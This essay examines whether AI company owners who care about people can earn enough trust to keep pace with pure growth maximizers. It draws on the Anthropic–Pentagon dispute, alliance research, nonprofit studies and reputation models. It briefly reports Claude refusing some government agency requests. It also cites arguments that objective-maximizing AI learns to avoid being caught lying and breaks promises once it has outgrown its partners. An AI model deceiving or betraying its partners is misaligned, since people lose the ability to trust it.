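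The Department has a serious case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military cannot plan with confidence if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it. Claude had refused some requests from a government health agency, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic fixed the problem. The Department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei said the company had no objection to that use.

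The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought the majority had read the law too broadly. She wrote that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic had told the Department openly what Claude would not do, whereas a saboteur would have hidden it.

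The dispute shows that people use "trust" in two ways. Lenders and postcard buyers want a partner that keeps its promises. Anthropic mostly offered the Department that kind of trust, because it stated its limits in advance. The Department wanted a supplier that would carry out any lawful request. A benign owner's refusals can make it more trustworthy in the first sense and less so in the second.

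The legal outcome is still uncertain. After the appeals ruling, the Department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the wider ban remained blocked. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision left US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18. By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had overturned several earlier rulings that favored the executive.

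### Did the government reward restraint?

The order of events suggests that the government cared more about usefulness and compliance than about restraint. Anthropic's two restrictions were already in place when it received its clearance and its $200 million agreement, so officials were willing to tolerate them in a product they wanted. Officials punished the company after it publicly refused their demand to drop the restrictions. The government was still defending its ban in court in April, when senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newly announced model it was offering for cyber defense. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had started to use the model.

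This is one dispute with one administration, and another administration might have valued the restrictions. If OpenAI's deal really included safeguards, officials also didn't treat all companies that wanted limits the same way. But nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic's refusal earned it favorable treatment from the executive branch.

Others did support Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Filing a brief is a smaller sacrifice than turning down a contract, and some supporters had their own reasons to help, such as several trade associations whose members feared the same treatment. Still, employees of rival companies rarely take a company's side in court.

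The most important protection came from Lin's ruling, and it would have been available to any company. The right to criticize the government does not depend on caring about people, so a growth maximizer that criticized tax policy would have it too. Courts may also give less protection in wartime. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the Department's needs during a military conflict against "financial harm to a single private company".

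Anthropic kept growing so fast throughout the dispute that even a loss of several billion dollars would have been small by comparison. Nobody knows whether it would have grown faster without the dispute, or whether its public stand attracted customers who replaced some of those it lost.

On September 29, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. As the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor, but no court can enforce the promise. The accord gave all six companies the same public recognition, although the Future of Life Institute had graded Anthropic well above xAI for safety the year before. Careless developers can sign such an accord as easily as careful ones, so signing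 doesn't help a government tell them apart. The outside audits might, if auditors report their findings and companies face consequences for bad ones.

State laws can also help a benign owner by narrowing the gap between its costs and a maximizer's, even if the owner earns no additional trust. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic was already publishing a safety plan, so SB 53 required some of its competitors to do what it had been doing voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI also expressed support for a similar law in New York. The effect of SB 53 is probably small, because the maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, and by November 2026 Anthropic was earning that much about every seven minutes.

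### Why states combine against some powers and not others

No court can order a state's rivals to leave it alone, so allies matter more to a state than to a firm. Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, argued that weaker states combine against whichever state is most threatening, rather than whichever is strongest. The threat depends on a state's total strength, how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. Walt studied 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states usually joined forces against a threatening power instead of siding with it.

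This theory can explain why most rich countries sided with the United States during the Cold War, even though the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was much closer to Western Europe, and Soviet aims looked more aggressive.

Allies can make up for slow growth. If a state has 30% of the world's military strength and every other state combines against it, it has 0.43 times the strength of its opponents. If a third of the remaining strength joins its side, its share rises to 53% and the ratio to 1.14. A state that grew one percentage point a year more slowly than its opponents would take about 98 years to lose that improvement. This comparison overstates the value of allies, because they help only with purposes they share and may leave at any time.

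It also overstates how much a state gains by being benign. Three of Walt's four sources of threat are unrelated to a state's values, and other governments cannot observe its intentions directly. So a state may fear a caring neighbor with a large army on its border more than a ruthless state across an ocean.

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2001) argues that a leading power can reassure weaker states by binding itself. Other states won't believe a promise of restraint alone, so the leader joins institutions that limit what it can do and give weaker states a say in its decisions. In return, they accept its leadership instead of resisting it. The leader spends less on coercion and can keep rules it likes even after its lead shrinks. The United States did this after 1945 through NATO and other institutions. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at binding themselves because outsiders can watch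 their debates and lobby their officials.

However, a leader can withdraw from an institution it created. A state loses least by leaving when it no longer needs its partners, so a state that expected AI to give it an overwhelming military lead would have trouble convincing anyone that it would stay.

### Do democracies keep their alliances and win their wars?

Researchers have mostly tested these ideas by comparing democracies with other governments. Democracy is a rough stand-in for benign values, since a government can care about its voters but treat foreigners badly. As with sovereign borrowing, limits on a government's power may reassure partners more than its kindness does.

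States usually honor their alliances. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, examined what each treaty required and found that states met their commitments 74.5% of the time when war broke out. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that democracies were less likely than other states to break their commitments.

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, finding that democracies were less likely to fight alongside an ally. Voters can replace the leaders who made a commitment, and the new leaders may answer to people who never wanted that commitment. Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies count. A democracy that stays out of a war its treaty did not require it to join has not broken the treaty, although its ally may be just as disappointed.

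The best-known figures on winning wars come from *Democracies at War* (2002), in which Reiter and Stam examined wars between 1816 and 1987.

| Type of government | Won, when it started the war | Won, when it was attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% | 63% |
| Mixed government | 58% | 40% |
| Dictatorship | 60% | 34% |

The 93% is less impressive than it looks, because it is 14 wins in only 15 wars. Reiter and Stam think democracies have an advantage because elected leaders avoid starting wars they might lose, since voters would punish them, and because democratic soldiers fight with more initiative. They do not credit allies, so on their account the democracies' record has little to do with other states trusting them. Choi (2004), in *Democratic Synergy and Victory in War*, disagreed and found that states were more likely to win when more of their partners were democracies.

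Democracies may not be more likely to win wars. Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, pointed out that Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in a draw and grouped states that joined a war later with those that were attacked. When he corrected both, democracies were not significantly more likely to win. He also described how President Johnson escalated the Vietnam War despite doubting that the United States could win, partly because he feared that backing down would hurt him politically at home.

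The evidence does not show that democracies are consistently better allies or more successful in war. A better argument for benign states comes from Walt's theory, which implies that they may avoid some wars because fewer states ally against them. Win rates can't measure that benefit because they only include wars that happened.

### When a state no longer needs its people

A government also has practical reasons to look after its citizens, and to favor companies that do, because it needs those citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased taxes on the rich far more than countries that did not. Once ordinary people were risking their lives, they could demand that the wealthy sacrifice something too.

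This reason would weaken if AI systems did the work and the fighting, as in the gradual disempowerment argument. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have reason to protect whichever company paid the most. A growth maximizer that spends nothing on people could grow faster and pay more tax, so the state might come to prefer it to a benign rival.

Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing most citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) studied 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that states more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. Established institutions may therefore survive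 a change in the source of government revenue, though oil states still need people as soldiers, police officers and clerks.

One reply to this worry is that officials and voters would still have the legal right to tax an AI company, revoke its license or break it up, even if they produced nothing themselves. Retired people show that political influence can outlast economic usefulness. Most no longer work and none fight, but governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. If AI put most people in the same position, a benign owner could look to the voters it had helped for protection.

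Formal power is only useful if someone carries out the orders. A president who wants to ignore an election today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many might refuse, while AI systems that faithfully obeyed the president would not refuse. Voters would keep their power only if the state's AI systems took instructions from lawful institutions instead of from whoever was in office, and if someone could check that they did.

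The two uses Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, matter because both would let a government control its citizens with much less help from other citizens. But Anthropic could not stop the government from buying them elsewhere, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had plenty of other suppliers.

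## Does caring about people earn more than keeping promises?

Most of the premiums described so far reward reliability. Bond buyers want their money back, eBay bidders want the postcard in the photograph, and merchants want agents who don't steal. An owner who cares about nobody can provide all of this. Suppose a growth maximizer honors every contract because it expects a clean record to earn more than any single breach would. It still pollutes wherever the law allows and spends nothing on people who can't pay. If counterparties only want their contracts honored, this owner earns the full trust premium and avoids most of the cost of the benign owner's values.

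*Response to nostalgebraist*, an essay from an online debate about whether AI systems would need kindness to cooperate, points out that companies routinely work together without caring about each other's profits. They write detailed contracts, put up collateral, check each other's audited accounts and ask around about a partner's track record. The essay acknowledges that altruism would save some legal work, because companies have to call in lawyers whenever circumstances change. But it predicts that very capable AI systems would cooperate so well by contract that this saving would hardly matter.

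The point about companies applies mainly to large American firms, which can rely on courts. According to the essay, in countries where people trust the courts less, managers planning a joint venture first share drinks and meet each other's families. They seem to want to know what a partner will do when no contract settles the matter.

### Ability, integrity and benevolence

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, whether or not you can monitor or control them. It divides trustworthiness into three parts. *Ability* is competence at a particular task. *Integrity* means following principles that the truster finds acceptable. *Benevolence* means wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive.

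Their main example is an employee choosing a mentor. An able and honest mentor may still have no attachment to the employee. If the employee admits a mistake, this mentor might use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. A kind mentor who doesn't understand office politics could also do real damage by telling the wrong person about the mistake.

The ruthless contract-keeper has ability, but whether it has integrity depends on who is judging. Mayer and colleagues say that a party committed only to profit would not count as having integrity unless the other side accepts that principle. A bank may accept it because it also exists to make money, but a family choosing a nursing home probably won't. Mayer and colleagues also argue that predictability is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep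 bad news to themselves.

Later research suggests that people care about all three parts of trustworthiness. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months and found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised their trust in top managers by changing how they saw the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity. Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, combined 132 samples and found that each part was related to trust even after accounting for the other two.

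Most of this research is about people at work, and it doesn't show what anyone would pay for a benevolent partner. Mayer and colleagues predict that benevolence should matter more as a relationship develops, because early on people can learn about a stranger's integrity from others but know little about the stranger's feelings toward them. If they are right, a benign owner would earn little from caring in a one-off sale and more in a partnership that lasts for years.

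### What a contract leaves to the owner

A contract is *incomplete* if it leaves some future situations to one party's discretion, as nearly all contracts do. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads medical scans, and the contract requires a certain score on a standard test. The seller later finds a cheaper version that gets the same score but misses more cases of a rare cancer. Switching to it would break no promise, but it would save the seller $1 million and cost the hospital and its patients $5 million.

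If the hospital expects a 10% chance each year of a situation like this, it should be willing to pay up to $500,000 more a year to an owner who would not take advantage of it. That restraint costs the owner an average of $100,000 a year. The ruthless contract-keeper can't earn this premium by honoring the contract, because the contract allows the switch.

Restraint is profitable here because the harm to the hospital is larger than the owner's gain. If the switch instead saved the owner $5 million and cost the hospital $1 million, the hospital would pay at most $100,000 a year for restraint that cost the owner $500,000. A sensible benign owner would then make the switch and compensate the hospital.

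Once somebody thinks of the rare cancer, the hospital can add it to the contract. AI systems might draft agreements that cover thousands of situations human lawyers would have missed, and each added situation would shrink the premium for benevolence. But AI may also produce new technologies and business methods so quickly that contracts go out of date sooner. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

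A ruthless owner could also promise to "act in the hospital's best interests", but neither the hospital nor a court can easily tell whether the owner has kept such a vague promise. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes a similar problem with AI systems built to maximize an objective, in which the rule "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". A ruthless owner would likewise care only about not getting caught breaking the promise.

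### Giving up the right to profits

People can make a vague promise more believable by giving up the money they would gain from breaking it. Hansmann (1980), in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, argued that this is why customers often choose nonprofits for services whose quality they can't judge. A nonprofit can't pay out any surplus to the people who control it, so they have less to gain by cutting quality. For example, someone who pays a charity to feed people overseas never sees the food arrive, and would have good reason to worry if the charity's owners could keep whatever they didn't spend on food.

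Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, compared how strongly private contractors and public managers are tempted to cut quality. A contractor keeps more of what it saves, so it works harder to reduce costs and ignores any damage to quality that the contract doesn't cover. In their main example, prisons, a contractor can save money by hiring cheaper guards and training them less, and no contract can spell out every situation in which a guard may use force. But the contractor also has more reason to invent better ways of doing the job. Hart and colleagues therefore favor private contractors when innovation matters a lot and cutting costs can do little hidden damage.

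In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), Glaeser and Shleifer show that a completely self-interested founder may choose to run a nonprofit because customers will pay it more. The founder can't take the surplus in cash but can enjoy some of it as perks, such as a nicer office, which are worth less to them than the same amount of cash.

Suppose customers will pay 120 for careful service, which costs 90 to provide, and 100 for careless service, which costs 80. They pay in advance and can't check what they get. The founder dislikes disappointing customers as much as losing 6 in cash.

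In an ordinary firm, carelessness saves 10 and feels to the founder like a loss of 6, so the founder is careless. Customers expect this and pay only 100. The founder makes 20 in cash, which is worth 14 after the loss of 6. Now suppose the founder runs a nonprofit and values each unit of surplus at half its worth in cash. The 10 saved by carelessness is then worth only 5, less than the loss of 6, so the founder is careful and customers pay 120. The surplus is 30, which is worth 15 to the founder, so running a nonprofit is slightly better.

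This works only because the founder already has some reason not to disappoint customers. Nonprofit status can make a weak concern for them strong enough to matter, but a founder who didn't mind disappointing them at all would be careless in a nonprofit too, since even a benefit of 5 would be worth having.

Nonprofit status also does little to restrain a growth maximizer, an owner who wants only to increase the resources under its control. A nonprofit can't pay dividends, but it can keep its surplus and expand, so such an owner would lose little. In the example, it would value the surplus in full. If customers mistook it for an ordinary nonprofit and paid 120, it would provide careless service and keep 40, twice what it could make as an ordinary firm. Nonprofit status therefore protects customers much better against an owner who wants to get rich than against one who wants to grow.

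### Nursing homes and hospitals

Nursing homes are a good test of whether nonprofits behave better, because many residents are too ill or confused to complain and their families see only part of the care. *Quality of Care in For-Profit and Not-for-Profit Nursing Homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies. In 40, every statistically significant difference favored nonprofit homes. Three consistently favored for-profit homes, and the rest were mixed or found no clear difference. On average, nonprofit homes had 11% more staff or better-qualified staff, and their residents had 9% lower odds of bedsores. Nonprofit homes also used physical restraints less and broke fewer rules, but those differences could have been due to chance.

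The strength of the profit motive may also matter. Private equity firms usually borrow heavily to buy companies, then try to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (Gupta et al., 2021) estimated that private equity ownership of a nursing home raised the death rate among its short-stay Medicare patients by 10%. That implies about 20,000 additional deaths over the 12 years studied.

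Hospitals show a smaller difference. Devereaux and colleagues (2002) combined studies covering about 26,000 US hospitals and 38 million patients, and found that adults in for-profit hospitals had a 2% higher risk of death. Sloan and colleagues (2001), in *Hospital Ownership and Cost and Quality of Care*, found no difference in Medicare patients' survival or recovery. The difference may be smaller than in nursing homes because hospital patients have doctors who can judge their care, while many nursing home residents have nobody to do so.

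Some nonprofit hospitals behaved much as a growth maximizer would. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), Duggan studied a California program that paid hospitals extra for treating many poor patients. Nonprofit hospitals were just as quick as for-profit ones to take the profitable patients from public hospitals. They mostly used the money to build up their financial assets instead of improving care for the poor.

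Nonprofit nursing homes seem to treat residents somewhat better than for-profit ones, but this hasn't brought them much growth either. For-profit companies run about 70% of US nursing homes, although nonprofits usually pay less tax. Medicaid, the public program that covers most long-term residents, doesn't pay a home more for being a nonprofit, and families often can't see the difference in care. Nonprofits also can't sell shares to pay for new buildings.

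### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI?

AI developers have the same problem as nursing homes, in a more extreme form. Nobody can write a contract that specifies how a company must use AI systems far more capable than today's, so outsiders have to worry about who will decide. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to reassure outsiders by limiting investors' power.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh other people's interests alongside those of shareholders. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) announced that trustees with no financial stake in the company would elect a growing number of its directors, and eventually a majority. Because they have no stake, the trustees wouldn't profit from approving a dangerous product. But under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic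 described this as a safeguard in case an untested arrangement went wrong. The founders still run the company, so outsiders also depend a good deal on the founders' values.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a company that the nonprofit controlled and that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back in 2023 showed the limits of that control. The nonprofit's board had the legal power to overrule people who wanted profit, but the company couldn't operate without its staff.

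OpenAI removed the limits on investors' returns when it reorganized in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A Foundation committee can also block a model's release. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

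In 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but it could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't reorganize by the end of the year. In Hansmann's theory, customers reward an organization for giving up profits, but here the investors who would have lost those profits offered up to $20 billion more for a structure that gave up less. An AI developer needs so much outside capital that its investors' wishes may count for more than those of its customers, most of whom probably know little about who appoints the board.

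Other investors have accepted weaker limits, putting tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic, a public benefit corporation. But its directors' duty to balance interests leaves them a lot of discretion, and neither company has yet shown that its structure would hold if safety required giving up most of its profits.

### When cooperation stops paying

Legal structures matter less if an owner would keep treating people well without them. In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition can produce cooperative values. An exchange about the talk explains why partners might care about an owner's motives.

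One commenter distinguished valuing friendship for its own sake from cooperating for the benefits. People who cooperate for the benefits may do so out of habit, without working them out each time. The commenter thought such habits were fragile, and compared them to using an appointment calendar for five years and then switching as soon as someone suggests a better one. Someone who values the friendship itself still has a reason to stay when cooperation stops benefiting them, while a calculating partner will betray you at once and a partner acting from habit will do so slightly later, when the idea occurs to them.

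The commenter cared about real friendship for moral reasons, but a purely selfish partner should also prefer an owner who will stay. Suppose a supplier would lose $100 million if an owner abandoned an unwritten understanding, and there is a 30% chance that the owner will someday profit by abandoning it. The supplier should be willing to give up as much as $30 million to deal with an owner who would honor the understanding anyway.

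This helps the benign owner only if the supplier can tell it is benign. If half of all owners would stay and the supplier can't tell which, it will give up at most $15 million to deal with any one of them rather than with an owner it knows would leave. The benign owner and the growth maximizer then get the same terms, so the benign owner earns no larger premium, even though the supplier cares a great deal about motives.

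Some owners might treat only observant partners well. If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* gives the example of a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats anyone who looks gullible. The page is about AI systems that make promises to humans, but an owner could behave the same way. It also notes that European colonists broke some of their treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, and that many rulers betrayed their backers after gaining power. An owner that outgrows its partners would face the same temptation, and its earlier behavior might reveal little about whether it would give in.

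### People with nothing to trade

A partner who can recognize genuine care may still pay only for care toward itself. Mayer and colleagues define benevolence as goodwill toward the person doing the trusting, which is much narrower than caring about people in general. An owner that cared about its lenders, suppliers and customers but no one else would earn any premium for benevolence without paying to support people who have nothing to offer it.

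Such an owner might even be a more attractive partner than one who cares about everybody. An owner who cares about strangers may refuse to help a partner do something profitable but harmful, or may break a promise to prevent a disaster. The Defense Department had a similar objection to Anthropic, whose two restrictions protected people outside the deal.

In the discussion of Millidge's talk, commenters reached a similar conclusion about AI systems. One, who appears to be Millidge, accepted that cooperation could spread without including humans. Another compared such a future to a world of only corporations, which can have reputations and keep agreements but don't matter for their own sake. A third suspected that cooperation had produced goodness mainly among humans of similar power, citing how humans have treated other animals.

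Partners have a selfish reason to value care for outsiders if they expect to become outsiders themselves. A worker who thinks AI will replace her in ten years may prefer an employer who supports people after they stop being useful. A small country may prefer an ally that won't abandon it when its ports no longer matter. Suppose the worker thinks she has a 50% chance of permanently losing her job, and the employer's support would then be worth $200,000 to her. Ignoring the delay, she should be willing to give up as much as $100,000 in pay over those ten years if she believes the employer will still care about her when she has nothing left to offer.

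A benign owner can earn this premium only while people still have labor, money or political power to trade. It would earn the premium during the transition to an AI economy but bear most of the cost of keeping its promise afterwards, when breaking it would be most tempting. A growth maximizer could make the same promise, pay the same reduced wages for ten years, and then break it.

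## Can a growth maximizer fake trustworthiness cheaply?

A growth maximizer can fake trustworthiness without giving up much growth if people judge it by its statements, donations and published policies. But if they judge it by conduct they can check, it has to behave well most of the time, which puts it at much the same competitive disadvantage as a benign owner. It can still betray its partners later, once betrayal is worth more to it than its reputation.

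### What makes a signal believable

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can identify able workers when they can't observe ability before hiring. In his example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. Education makes neither more productive, but *y* units of it cost an able worker *y*/2 and a less able one *y*. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement raises a worker's wage by 1, so less able workers won't do it if *y\** is above 1, and able workers will if *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, which economists call a *separating* outcome. In a *pooling* outcome, both groups behave alike and employers can't tell them apart.

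By the same reasoning, a signal of good character distinguishes benign AI owners from maximizers only if it reduces a benign owner's growth by less than the trust premium and a maximizer's by more. If a signal reduces a maximizer's growth by k times as much as a benign owner's, the smallest signal that works uses up 1/k of the benign owner's premium. With a premium of 3 points a year and a k of 2, the benign owner keeps 1.5 points, enough to offset a one-point loss of growth from its values. With a k of 1.2, it keeps only half a point and falls behind.

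Many things companies do to look good cost every owner the same. Giving away $10 million slows a benign owner's growth as much as a maximizer's. If the gift attracts more than $10 million of extra profit, the maximizer will make it too. If it attracts less, only the benign owner will give, because it cares about the recipients. The gift then shows that the owner is benign but leaves it with less money than the maximizer.

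Expensive advertising, which Klein and Leffler thought could reassure customers, has a similar weakness. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* describes an earlier model by Schmalensee in which "fly-by-night" firms could profitably enter a market, advertise, sell bad products for one period and disappear.

A benign owner does better with a signal that takes away options it would never use. Suppose it promises to pay $100 million if an auditor ever catches it dumping waste. If it doesn't intend to dump waste and the auditor makes no mistakes, the promise costs it nothing beyond the audit. A maximizer that makes the same promise has to stop dumping or risk losing the money. An honest signal may therefore look cheap because only those who would lie bear the expense. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, prove a related point about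 animals, that signals can be honest without burdening the honest sender, even when sender and receiver have conflicting interests.

### A conscience that other people can see

People sometimes reveal their intentions without meaning to. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, pointed out that someone who blushes when lying will suffer embarrassment, but may benefit from being known as a blusher whenever a deal requires trust. Akdeniz and Van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, explain that a commitment to act unselfishly can benefit you even though the unselfish acts themselves leave you worse off, because the commitment changes how other people treat you. This works even between people who will never meet again, as long as they can tell who is committed.

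Frank's model shows how many cheats survive when telling people apart takes effort. Two honest partners get 4 each, and two cheats get 2 each. When a cheat deals with an honest person, the cheat gets 6 and the honest person gets 0. An honest person can give up 1 to check people's characters and deal only with someone honest, which leaves 3. An honest person who doesn't check gets, on average, 4 times the share of honest people in the population.

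If fewer than three quarters of people are honest, checking is worth the money. Honest people then find each other and get 3, while cheats are left with each other and get 2, so honesty spreads. If more than three quarters are honest, checking is a waste of money, so honest people stop doing it. Cheats then earn 2 more than honest people, and cheating spreads. The population settles at three quarters honest and one quarter cheats.

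Lowering the cost of checking reduces the share of cheats, but some always survive. Cutting that cost from 1 to 0.1 would reduce cheats from 25% of the population to 2.5%. Frank likewise says in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* that the harder character is to detect, the larger the proportion of cheats.

Once the proportions of honest people and cheats stop changing, both groups do equally well on average, because otherwise one would still be growing at the other's expense. So in this model, a visible conscience lets honest people survive but not take over. For benign AI owners, that would mean keeping their share of the world's wealth without increasing it.

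The model also assumes that no cheat can pass a check. With the same payoffs, if more than 36% of cheats can pass, checking never improves a person's payoff, whatever the mix of honest people and cheats. Nobody then checks, so cheats always earn 2 more than honest people, and honesty dies out.

Biologists know this objection as the "green beard" problem. Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gave its carriers a green beard and made them tend to help others who had one. Such a gene could spread, but so could a mutation that kept the beard and dropped the helping. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, agrees with critics that Frank's model gives no reason for leaving out cheats who carry the honest marker. He thinks Frank's broader account of emotion can supply one. If the same emotion causes both blushing and honesty, people can't lose one without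 losing the other.

People can read character to some extent. In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, strangers talked for half an hour, then predicted who would cheat them in a prisoner's dilemma. More than half of those they expected to cheat did so, compared with about a quarter of everyone. But such predictions may not be accurate enough to give honest people an advantage. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), Fehr and Fischbacher also found that people predicted their partners' choices better than chance, yet selfish players still earned more than those who cooperated when they expected their partners to.

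In *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), Frank restates his view that economists may assume people have unselfish tastes only if they can plausibly show that those tastes don't stop people from acquiring resources in competition with others. This standard is very close to the question of whether benign owners can keep up with growth maximizers.

A company has no involuntary expressions such as blushing, but its founders do, and an investor who spends years with them may learn something about their characters. Once an owner deals with others through AI systems, however, the letters and voices that reach counterparties may reveal nothing about how the owner feels. The visible sign of kindness, the "beard" in Koliofotis's terms, is then no longer tied to kindness itself, so a counterparty would have to judge the owner by its actions.

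### Behaving well until betrayal pays

If partners judge an owner by its record, a maximizer can build a good record by behaving well. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed how long such imitation can last. Their example is a chain store with shops in many towns. In each town in turn, a competitor decides whether to open a shop, and the chain can respond by starting a price war or sharing the market. A price war costs an ordinary chain more than sharing would. The chain will share in the last town because there are no later competitors to deter. A price war in the second-to-last town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Trust fails in the same way when everyone knows which deal will be the last.

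Kreps and Wilson then assumed a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. Suppose the chance is 10%, and a competitor stays away if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. An ordinary chain would fight in any of the early towns to keep competitors unsure whether it enjoys price wars, so they stay away from every town except the last three. If the chance is only 1%, they still stay away from all but the last six. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reached similar conclusions with more realistic detail about how firms compete.

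The same reasoning applies to honesty, as Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that year. If even a few owners would keep their word when breaking it would benefit them, a calculating owner has reason to behave like them until near the end. This partly solves the problem of the last deal, but it also makes imitation more profitable when some owners are benign. If everyone knew that no owner was honest for its own sake, nobody would take a clean record as a reason to trust an owner in the final deal.

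A maximizer will keep faking trustworthiness as long as its reputation is worth more than the best available betrayal. Suppose the trust premium, net of the cost of earning it, brings an owner 2 a year forever. That income is worth 2/0.05 = 40 today at 5% interest, and 67 at 3%. An owner who discounts the future at 5% would therefore gain from a betrayal that brought in 50 and destroyed the reputation, but an owner who discounts it at 3% would lose. If AI made the economy grow so fast that money earned 20% a year and the premium stayed at 2, the reputation would be worth only 10, and much smaller betrayals would become profitable.

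While it waits, a maximizer that fully imitates a benign owner bears the same values cost and grows no faster. Suppose the owner at 5% has to wait 30 years for its chance to betray. Betrayal will then gain it 50 − 40 = 10, which is worth only 2.3 today, little more than a year's net premium. During those 30 years, the difference between this owner and a benign one would hardly matter to anyone who dealt with it.

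Most maximizers would look for a way to fake trustworthiness that takes fewer resources than full imitation. They can copy the conduct that counterparties notice and reward, such as paying debts, and skip whatever nobody checks. Only someone who examined unrewarded conduct, such as how the owner treats people with nothing to trade, would then see a difference.

Patience also protects partners only against small betrayals. An owner who declines to gain 50 by betraying a partner, because its reputation is worth 67, can still wait for a betrayal worth 1,000. If a betrayal would give it lasting control over a market or a government, it may lose no premium, because others would have to keep dealing with it. Goodman, a researcher on human evolution at Cambridge, raises a similar worry about human societies. He begins with a remark by the nineteenth-century archbishop Richard Whately, that someone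 who is honest because honesty is the best policy is not an honest man. Goodman's worry is that cooperation may last in some societies only because free riders have not had an opportunity to defect.

### Why imitators eventually give themselves away

A maximizer may be able to get away with small betrayals instead of waiting for one huge one. Outsiders often see only results, so they may not be able to tell a betrayal from bad luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that under these conditions a maximizer that only imitates trustworthiness can't keep its reputation forever.

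Once customers are nearly certain that a seller is honest, they blame bad results on bad luck and hardly change their opinion. A single act of cheating then barely hurts the seller's reputation, so a seller who only pretends to be honest will start to cheat. Each act of cheating makes a bad result slightly more likely. Over a long enough period, the bad results form a pattern that bad luck can't explain, and customers learn that the seller is dishonest.

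Cripps and colleagues don't say how soon this happens, and it could take a very long time. Suppose customers complain about 5% of an honest seller's deals through no fault of the seller, and observers start out thinking a particular seller is equally likely to be honest or an imitator. The table shows roughly how many deals observers would need to see to be 99% sure that the seller was an imitator.

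| Complaints about the imitator | Deals needed to expose it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 220 |
| 7% | 1,200 |
| 5.5% | 18,000 |

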